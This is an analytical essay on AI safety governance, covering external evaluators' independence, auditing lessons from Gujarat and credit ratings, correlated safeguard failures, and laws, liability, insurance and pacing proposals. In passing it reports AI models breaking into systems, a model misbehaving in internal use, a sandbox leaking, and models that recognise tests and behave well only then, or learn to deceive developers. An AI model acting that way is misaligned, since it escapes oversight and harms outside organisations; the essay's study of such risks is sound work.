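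Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and too little independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The rules for financial auditors would probably exclude many people with such ties.

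Gyges is right that external evaluators lack the authority of a bank supervisor, who can demand records and order changes, and whom the bank can't ask to leave. The criticism about independence is harder to assess. In November METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an awkward question, so its ties to the company have not made it uncritical. But friendship is more likely to make a reviewer give the company extra benefit of the doubt than to make the reviewer hide something, and outsiders would find such leniency very hard to detect. Anthropic's conflict rules exclude housemates and spouses but not close friends.

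METR is funded by donations and does not depend on developers for its income. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Companies do give it access and free use of their models. Other evaluators may be in a weaker position. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells services built on Claude and would have more to lose than METR by offending Anthropic.

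### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured the factory's emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator, which could fine the factory or close it. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor known to be strict could expect to lose business.

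Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They took 473 plants and divided them at random into two groups. Plants in one group kept the usual arrangement. For the other group, the experiment changed four things over two years:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose.
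2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they reported.
3. Other technicians returned to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and repeated some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the technicians.

Auditors under the usual system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. An unusually large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors were choosing a number that would pass instead of measuring.

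Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. This is very close to the replacement test for a structural cause, because the same firms reported differently under a different arrangement.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because they could no longer hide their emissions and the regulator, which seldom punished small violations, could be severe with extreme ones. In a later study, the same researchers found that sending government inspectors to plants about twice as often did little to reduce average pollution, partly because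 the extra visits did not concentrate on the worst offenders. Together, the studies suggest that more scrutiny helps most when it finds cases that somebody is prepared to act on.

The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. A state that adopted only the central pool, for instance, might get a smaller benefit.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. The agencies then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, and those companies wanted high ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could show a package of mortgages to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The US commission that investigated the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had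 given its top rating in 2006.

Those downgrades don't prove that the fees corrupted the ratings, because the agencies had also failed to foresee a national fall in house prices. Better evidence comes from the period between 1970, when Moody's started charging issuers, and 1974, when Standard & Poor's did the same. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Xuefeng Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds during that period. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds where the agency had most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

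This can happen without anyone lying. Rating a bond involves judgment, and an analyst who knows that a client may leave can decide each doubtful point in the client's favour. Judging the risk from an AI model involves far more doubtful points.

### What AI companies could copy

Payment is the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund that hired evaluators at a fixed rate, so that no evaluator's income depended on a particular company. This would help commercial auditors most. METR doesn't rely on fees, but it can lose access just as an auditor can lose a client, so a complete reform would also have to stop developers from deciding who gets access. The Trust's power to approve reviewers limits Anthropic's control over this, but Anthropic still proposes them.

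Random assignment is harder, because it needs a fairly large pool of qualified people. If only three organisations can competently test whether a model is deceptive, a company can cultivate good relations with all of them. Developers also compete with evaluators for researchers and can usually pay more. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help the pool grow by committing to work with new organisations, which would show founders and donors that there is demand.

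Rechecking may work even better for AI than for factories in one respect. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, but a company can store an exact copy of a model, so a second team can repeat the first team's tests months later. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and expert evaluators mattered as well as access. But the second team can check only whether a score was right, not whether a model that got that score will cause a catastrophe. By the time anyone knew that, it would be too late to adjust an evaluator's pay.

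Gujarat's auditors could also compare their readings with a fixed limit, 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre of gas, and tell whether a plant exceeded it. AI evaluators have no such limit. METR and Anthropic could agree that a risk was "very low" while disagreeing about whether the evidence showed it, and neither could appeal to a published standard. Without one, a developer can dismiss almost any objection as a difference of opinion.

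Secrecy is another obstacle. Internal data on how a company trains its models could help a competitor a great deal, and an evaluator that works inside several companies would be an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Some of Anthropic's redactions are therefore probably justified, but the company has an obvious interest in how much it redacts.

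*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, proposes a way to fill some of the gaps in external evaluation. Brundage founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing, after leaving OpenAI. Auditors would examine a whole company as well as its models, with secure access to non-public information, and check the company's claims against agreed standards. The proposal would also limit a company's power to shape an audit's scope and conclusions.

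Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and have to take a good deal on trust. At the highest, they would check continuously and thoroughly enough to catch a company that was trying to deceive them. Governments might want that much confidence before relying on a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers in general, and the second, with deeper access across the organisation, as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Using these levels would stop a company from presenting a week of tests as a full audit. But the levels only describe how far to trust an auditor's conclusion, and a company could still ignore even a fully trustworthy one.

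### Whether publication is enough

Some people think that evaluators don't need power over releases, because publishing their findings will change how companies behave. There is good evidence for this from other fields. In the late 1990s, US water suppliers had to start reporting any violations of drinking-water standards to their customers, and the larger suppliers had to mail the report to every customer. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), they estimated that the rule cut violations by 30–44% among the suppliers that had to mail their reports. Most of these suppliers' customers could not switch suppliers, so fear of losing business is unlikely to explain the improvement. Embarrassment and political pressure may have been enough.

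AI companies respond to scrutiny too, sometimes before anyone has published anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found its fourth break-in while assembling records to share with METR. Its first search, by an AI agent, had missed those records. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The prospect of an outsider reading the records led Anthropic to look again before METR had reviewed them.

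Scrutiny worked in that case because the problem was a definite event that the company could find and report. Water customers also received definite facts about whether their supplier had violated a standard. When METR reports that a model has plausibly crossed an early warning threshold but can't show most of its best evidence, few readers know whether to be alarmed. Publication also works slowly. It can shame a company into running a better survey next time, but a finding that arrives three months after a release is too late to prevent anything the model did in those months.

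Developers could make publication more effective without giving evaluators a veto. Before releasing a model, a company could publish any unresolved objection with its reply and name whoever decided to go ahead. A chief executive who overruled the evaluators would then have to explain why while there was still time to stop the release. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 shows that a company can publish an objection without serious harm to itself. The delay would be short if the evaluators had started early enough.

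## Whether several imperfect safeguards add up to protection

Safety teams, preparedness frameworks and external evaluators all have serious weaknesses, but developers use them together. If an evaluator catches most of what a safety team misses, the combination could be much safer than either alone.

### The Swiss cheese model

In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving, and a danger usually gets through only when the holes in many slices line up. Reason developed the idea over about ten years, partly under the influence of John Wreathall, according to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020).

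Several mediocre safeguards can together provide very good protection if they fail independently, meaning that one safeguard's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. If three such safeguards each miss 10% of dangers, only 0.1% of dangers (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a rushed launch, disables all three in 5% of cases, and that they work independently in the other 95%. The share of dangers that gets through is

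0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%.

This is about 50 times as high as before, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Improving the safeguards one by one therefore achieves very little.

| Change | Dangers that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Improve all three safeguards so that each misses only 1% | 5.0% |
| Add a fourth that misses 10% and fails from the same cause | 5.0% |
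| Add a fourth that misses 50% but is immune to the shared cause | 2.5% |
| Make the shared cause half as common | 2.6% |

A poor safeguard that fails independently can be worth more than a good one that fails when the others do.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example, with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard, if their failures always coincided. Dung and Mai then asked which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven techniques for making AI models behave safely. One condition was that a model learns early in training to deceive its developers. The techniques that are easy to adopt shared almost all their weaknesses, because they rely on the same basic training process.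 The two with the fewest weaknesses would make a developer's models perform much worse.

Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory, and it does not cover safety teams, frameworks or evaluators. But it suggests that competition can also do damage by leading hurried developers to choose protections that take little time or money, since those protections tend to fail together.

### What the three safeguards have in common

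Safety teams, frameworks and evaluators all depend on the developer for the same four things.

| | Safety team | Preparedness framework | External evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Tests the versions of the model it receives | Relies largely on the team's results | Sees the evidence the company shares |
| Deadline | Has less time to draw out the model's abilities | Calls for a decision shortly before launch | May have less than two weeks |
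| Budget | Needs staff and computing power | Calls for protections that the company must pay for | Often needs fees or free access |
| Definition of danger | Tests mainly for listed threats | Sets thresholds only for those threats | Often checks claims about the same threats |

Suppose Heron is extraordinarily good at persuading people, a danger that OpenAI's framework no longer tracks. The safety team has no threshold to test against, the framework requires no protections, and the company has asked its evaluators to test for hacking and biology risks. All three safeguards miss the danger even if everyone does their job well. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could also get past all three.

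Critics have questioned the cheese metaphor. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the model's holes open and close at random. However, someone who wants help with a weapon will look for holes, and a capable AI model might too. Holes also don't open at random when a launch date leaves everyone short of time. Reason's wider theory does allow for this. He distinguished active failures, which are unsafe acts by the people operating a system, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses, such as time pressure and understaffing, that result from decisions by designers and managers. He compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

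Multiplying the failure rates also assumes that any one safeguard could stop a danger without help. But somebody has to notice the danger and somebody else has to act. Suppose the safety team notices 90% of dangerous models and the chief executive acts on 90% of its warnings. The company then stops 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of dangerous models. If it adds an independent evaluator who also notices 90%, together they notice 99%, but the company still stops only 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 89%. Adding more evaluators can never raise this above 90%, because the same chief executive handles every warning and acts on only 90% of them.

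Aircraft engineers have a similar problem. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that a system with backups also needs something to decide which part has failed, and that engineers can't keep adding backups for that too. In 1989, one engine of a British Midland 737 failed, the pilot shut down the other one by mistake, and the plane crashed.

Downer also describes backups that failed together for reasons nobody had considered. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, though the crew restarted them. On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, the main and backup guidance computers ran identical software. Both received a number too large for the software to handle, and they shut down within milliseconds of each other.

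Engineers try to avoid this by designing the backup differently, sometimes with a separate team. Experiments suggest that such backups make a system safer than identical ones do, but less safe than fully independent ones would. One reason may be that people with similar training solve the same problem in similar ways. The same probably applies to AI evaluation, because many evaluators belong to the same small professional community as the safety teams and use similar tests. If each of three safeguards missed 10% of dangers and any one of them could stop a danger, the share getting through would be somewhere between 0.1% (if they failed independently) and 10% (if they all missed the same dangers), and nobody has the data to say where.

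### When safeguards cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that extra safeguards could make some technologies safe at all. He developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979 and set it out in *Normal Accidents*, which first appeared in 1984. It concerns systems with two features:

- **Interactive complexity** means that parts of the system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand.
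- **Tight coupling** means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, which leaves little time to correct a mistake.

Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He called such accidents "normal" and concluded that people should not build these systems if an accident would be extremely serious. Adding safeguards may make accidents more likely, because it adds complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

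Downer uses an imaginary aircraft to show that a backup can increase risk even without complexity. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight. The aircraft can fly on a single engine, but one engine failure in ten is an explosion that destroys it. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8%. With four, the chance that all of them fail without exploding is much lower, but the chance that at least one explodes is higher, so the overall risk rises to about 3.9%.

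AI developers have already had accidents of this kind. The hacking tests that reached real organisations in 2026 were safeguards, since testers ran them to find out whether the models were dangerous. But the tests also allowed the models to do things they could not have done otherwise.

AI development has Perrow's first feature, since nobody can predict everything a new model will do. The second varies from case to case. An AI agent may act faster than people can follow, and nobody can recall a model after thieves have copied it. But a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, as OpenAI did when its model for long tasks misbehaved in internal use.

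Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because the only way he considered of making a system safer was to add backups. Engineers can often do better by removing a hazard, simplifying a design or loosening the connections between its parts. OpenAI loosened a connection when it cut its research models off from the internet after the Hugging Face breach. This made an attack harder without OpenAI having to understand why a model might attack someone. But such measures can make a model less useful, so competition discourages them too.

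The political scientist Scott Sagan applied similar reasoning to people. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that posting more guards at American nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises his three reasons: a single cause may defeat all the guards, people may check less carefully when they know others will check too, and an organisation that feels protected may take more risks. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers will bypass any safeguard that stops them finishing their work, for instance by propping open a locked door.

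Norman's example of careless checking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed. It crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem, but he can't show that fewer would have done better. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three reasons why extra guards could backfire, though a simulation can't show how often they do.

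There is no good evidence yet that AI safety staff check less carefully because evaluators will check after them, or that evaluators check less carefully because staff have already checked. A company could reduce the risk with little effort by agreeing in advance who is responsible for each test.

### Lessons from aircraft carriers

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few disasters, which seems to count against Perrow. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe three they were studying: air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers.

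The carriers were the most surprising because their crews were young and mostly inexperienced, and almost everyone aboard had moved on within about 40 months. Rochlin and colleagues thought this turnover partly helped, because it forced the crew to keep training and re-examining how they did things. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty to suspend flights, without asking permission, on seeing a serious danger. The Navy didn't punish sailors who turned out to be wrong, and often publicly congratulated those who were right. The system had so little slack that when one ship lost two weeks of preparation to save money, the risks to its crew and equipment were visibly higher.

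Reason adds that such organisations expect to make mistakes. They rehearse familiar failures and try to imagine new ones. When something goes wrong, they look for changes to the whole system instead of a local repair.

Dulac and colleagues argue that these organisations had easier problems than Perrow's theory describes. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can postpone its flights in bad weather. Carrier landings still have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities. On this view, carriers don't refute Perrow's theory, because their operations are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Rochlin and colleagues saw more complexity and less stability on carriers than Dulac and colleagues describe. But both accounts imply that the Navy's success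 depended on conditions that other organisations may lack. AI developers meet few of those conditions.

One is stable technology. Carriers have changed a great deal since the 1940s, but their crews had years to adapt to each major innovation, such as jet aircraft. AI developers replace their models within months, and the models' abilities grow so quickly that a safety team's experience with one model may be a poor guide to the next.

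Another is frequent feedback from small failures. AI developers could have plenty, because so many people use their models. But a company learns from a small failure only if it notices. Anthropic found break-ins by its models only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and one of the break-ins had happened six months earlier. Small failures also give little warning of a kind of failure that only a more capable model could cause.

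AI companies are furthest from meeting the condition that leaders put safety before output. An aircraft carrier's peacetime flights are mainly meant to train people and get them back safely, so safety and output seldom conflict. But an AI company has to release models to earn money, and junior employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have no formal power to stop a release.

OpenAI's new monitoring rule is closer to the Navy's practice, since staff should pause an activity that sets off an alarm unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false. This is practical because a brief pause is a minor setback, like an aircraft having to circle and try to land again. AI companies can therefore probably copy the Navy's methods for everyday monitoring, but doing so for launch decisions would be much harder because a false alarm might delay a launch by weeks.

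### Whether safeguards create false reassurance

A weak safeguard could do more harm than good if it led people to stop asking for a better one. Critics often make this claim about AI companies, usually without measuring anyone's beliefs or behaviour. Other fields have better evidence.

Backups have sometimes made staff overconfident. Before the ash incident, the aviation industry thought the loss of all four engines was so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Dulac and colleagues report that confidence in a backup O-ring contributed to the decision to launch Challenger, but the backup failed after the primary seal did.

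Regulators can also trust backups too much. Downer explains that the US aviation regulator wants safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no laboratory can test for this directly. Manufacturers instead multiply the failure rates of separate parts, as in the 0.1% calculation, and the result can look much more certain than it is. Downer objects to treating the calculation as proof, but he doesn't conclude that backups are useless.

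The closest evidence on the public comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz. They ran experiments on how American voters, environmental activists and government officials reacted when companies voluntarily limited their own pollution. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, especially when every company in the industry took part. Most leading AI developers now have a safety framework, so something similar could be happening with AI, but nobody seems to have run the same kind of experiment on it.

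Critics use the word "safetywashing" for presenting something as an advance in safety when it is not. The charge is hard to test when it concerns a company's motives, but *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, tested a narrower version. It compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, with their general abilities. On many of these benchmarks, more capable models scored better. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model, which might be more dangerous. The study shows that some common measures could mislead people, but it did not examine whether companies had used them dishonestly or whether anyone had become less cautious as a result.

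Anthropic's promise to pause provides some direct evidence about AI, because it seems to have reassured some people more than it should have. But nobody knows how many, or what they would have done without it. Companies' frameworks probably made it easier to regulate by giving some lawmakers something to build on, but they might still have led to weaker laws than legislators would otherwise have passed.

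### Whether partial safety is worth much

People who agree that current safeguards are inadequate still disagree about how much a small improvement matters. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks every reduction in risk is valuable. He wants companies to achieve the most risk reduction for a given commercial cost, because very costly rules with small benefits could provoke a backlash against safety work in general.

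Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, hold nearly the opposite view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods will kill everyone. They want an international halt. They think companies are so far below the necessary standard that somewhat more care would barely change the outcome.

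The two positions imply different curves relating effort to the chance of survival. On a steady curve, each unit of effort adds about the same amount. Yudkowsky has argued for a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. In the example below, each unit of effort x multiplies the odds of survival by ten, so that the chance of survival is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(3 − x)).

The figures are invented to show the shapes.

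| Units of effort | Survival on a steady curve | Survival on an S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 75% | 1% |
| 2 | 80% | 9% |
| 3 | 85% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 91% |
| 5 | 95% | 99% |

The first unit adds five percentage points on the steady curve and less than one on the S-shaped curve. But the third unit adds 41 points on the S-shaped curve, so someone who accepts that curve may still value small improvements highly, depending on how much effort the world has already made.

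Uncertainty about where the curve is steep also favours small improvements. If the steep part is equally likely to be centred on one, three or five units of effort, the first unit adds about 14 points on average, almost entirely because safety might be fairly easy. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this possibility deserves hardly any weight, and much of their case depends on that claim.

The S shape makes most sense when many things must all go right. If survival depends on 20 conditions and each has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all 20 is about 1%. Raising each chance to 90% increases the total to only 12%, but raising each to 99% increases it to 82%. Yudkowsky and Soares think superhuman AI is like this, partly because people who lost control of it would not get a second attempt. The steady curve fits a world with many separate dangers. If each of 20 dangers has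 a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, removing any one adds almost one percentage point to the chance of survival.

Both sides may therefore be right about different risks. AI helping a novice make a known weapon is one danger among many, and a filter that stops half the attempts probably prevents much harm. Controlling an AI system more capable than its overseers seems more likely to need every safeguard to work. Much of the dispute is then about which danger matters more.

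A developer could gather evidence on whether protections fail gradually or all at once by applying the same protections to each new generation of models. If every generation got past them slightly more often, that would favour Karnofsky's approach. If the protections held for several generations and then all failed together, that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares. The existing evidence is mixed. Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulations, which looks like gradual progress, but this may be partly because they recognised the test.

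Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly object that a model too weak to escape human control can't show what a stronger one would do. But that objection makes their view very hard to test before it is too late. Their case would be more persuasive if they predicted which protections would fail in the next few generations of models, and the predictions came true.

The shape of the curve also affects how much false reassurance matters. Suppose a new safeguard is worth one unit of effort but lowers the chance of a treaty, worth four units, by five percentage points. On the steady curve, the safeguard adds about five points to the chance of survival and the lower chance of a treaty takes away about one, so the safeguard is well worth having. On the S-shaped curve, the gain is less than one point and the loss is more than four.

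## What laws, audits and joint agreements can change

If a safeguard fails because of the pressures on a company, replacing its staff won't help. A law, a court, an insurer or a pact between rivals might change those pressures. Several laws already apply to frontier developers, though they mostly require companies to write their own rules and follow them.

### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main requirement is that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the framework. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million. Illinois's SB 315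 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how. Companies can sign the code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to write a framework, follow it, and proceed with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

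| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a framework exist? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign the code |
| Must the company follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign the code |
| Must outsiders check? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Under the code, usually, with exceptions |
| Can an authority stop a model? | No | No | No | Yes, but only on the EU market |

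The bill New York's legislature first passed would have banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out the ban.

In the earlier example, a delay cost the company $10 billion, which is 10,000 times a $1 million fine. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, which is large enough to affect a launch decision.

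The effect of a duty to follow a framework also depends on what the framework contains. California's SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The duty may also lead company lawyers to prefer vaguer frameworks. OpenAI (2026) says its preparedness framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires, and these are probably the easiest for the company to drop.

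### Making developers pay for harm to others

Courts can make a company pay for some of the harm it does to outsiders. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a California computer-crime law and argue that the company is not excused just because the model acted on its own. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might face large and unpredictable legal claims.

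The threat of a lawsuit is a limited deterrent when a catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth. Victims may also be unable to prove which model helped an attacker. Amodei wants AI companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him with approval. But a court may struggle to decide what reasonable care means for a model unlike any before it. If every developer tests for nine days, the court may consider that reasonable. Strict liability avoids this question by making a company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is necessary but can't ensure safety without regulation.

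Insurance can make a company pay every year for the risk of a future disaster. Suppose an insurer covers Heron's maker for $50 billion and puts the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount at one in 1,000, for an expected cost of $50 million a year. If better monitoring halved that chance, the company could save $25 million a year, which gives its finance department a reason to support the safety team. Insurers can also inspect a company, refuse to cover it, or make it bear part of each loss.

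However, insured companies may take less care because somebody else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's checks outweigh this effect, and they don't always. Some insurers have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to comply superficially and hide information. Trout therefore opposes a broad requirement to insure against routine AI risks. He favours requiring insurance only for catastrophes, through a single specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own together. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because it would still be covering its losses with its own money.

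The US nuclear industry has had something like this since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each reactor's owner buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Every owner therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. But the fund would not cover the worst accidents. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. An AI fund would also have to set prices without any record of past catastrophes, and a price based on a guess could reward the wrong precautions.

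### Making everyone wait

A company that waits alone may fall behind, but if all companies have to wait equally long, none falls behind the others. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* wanted governments to have tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Companies can't easily coordinate a slowdown themselves, because US competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, so a private pact could be illegal.

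In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry had to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also have the authority to block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

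Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and each model lets its researchers work 50% faster than the last. With a 60-day wait, the researchers would spend half of each cycle at the old speed and get about 17% less done. With a 90-day wait, they would get 25% less done. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In this example, that would reduce the researchers' output by about 4%.

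Lotz also reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is evidence that a company can withstand a voluntary delay of several weeks. But Anthropic chose the length itself, and outsiders have no earlier public date to compare it with.

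A law requiring companies to wait before using a new model internally would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would need to know when training had finished and whether researchers had started using the model. A company might also release many small updates and say that none counted as a new model.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes requirements that would become stricter whenever the industry as a whole sped up, much as bank regulators can demand larger reserves during a lending boom. For each model that a company uses internally, Mehta would estimate the possible damage as

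C × A × R,

where C is the effective computing power used in training, A is how independently the model can act, and R is how many people and systems it can reach. A and R run from 0 to 1. A higher score would call for more testing, more audits and slower deployment. Suppose Heron has C = 100 and A = 0.9. With R = 0.5 it scores 45, but in a sandbox that lowers R to 0.01 it scores only 0.9. The lower score is misleading if the sandbox leaks, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Mehta would therefore set a minimum R for very capable models. The proposal is to begin with a voluntary pilot, which seems sensible, since nobody yet knows whether such scores would predict damage.

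### Regulatory capture and weak bills

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company would use regulation to protect itself from competitors. VandeHei and Allen report that he argued large companies could absorb the fixed costs of complying, but the makers of many small, specialised models could not. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earned $50 billion, but 10% for one that earned $500 million.

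This objection is strong against a law that covers everyone, but weaker against laws like California's, which place their main duties on companies above the revenue threshold. Exempting smaller companies also has a drawback, because anyone can download some smaller models and remove their protections.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but sees a different problem with Amodei's role, which is that Anthropic is winning the race. A company in the lead has a reason to favour rules that slow everyone equally, because they would preserve its lead. Such rules could still be good for the public, but legislators should look most closely at what a company's proposal would leave it free to do.

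In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

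The most serious weakness seems to be that the government would have to prove the danger, even though the company would know much more about its model. By the time anyone could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, it might be too late to prevent it.

Anthropic's public position on state laws has changed. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have let states regulate only matters outside the safety functions covered by federal law. In November, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal safety law in most areas. Mowshowitz welcomed this but still considers even the best of Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate. A bill containing the November principles could satisfy some critics, depending on who had to prove what before the government could act.

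### Getting information out of the company

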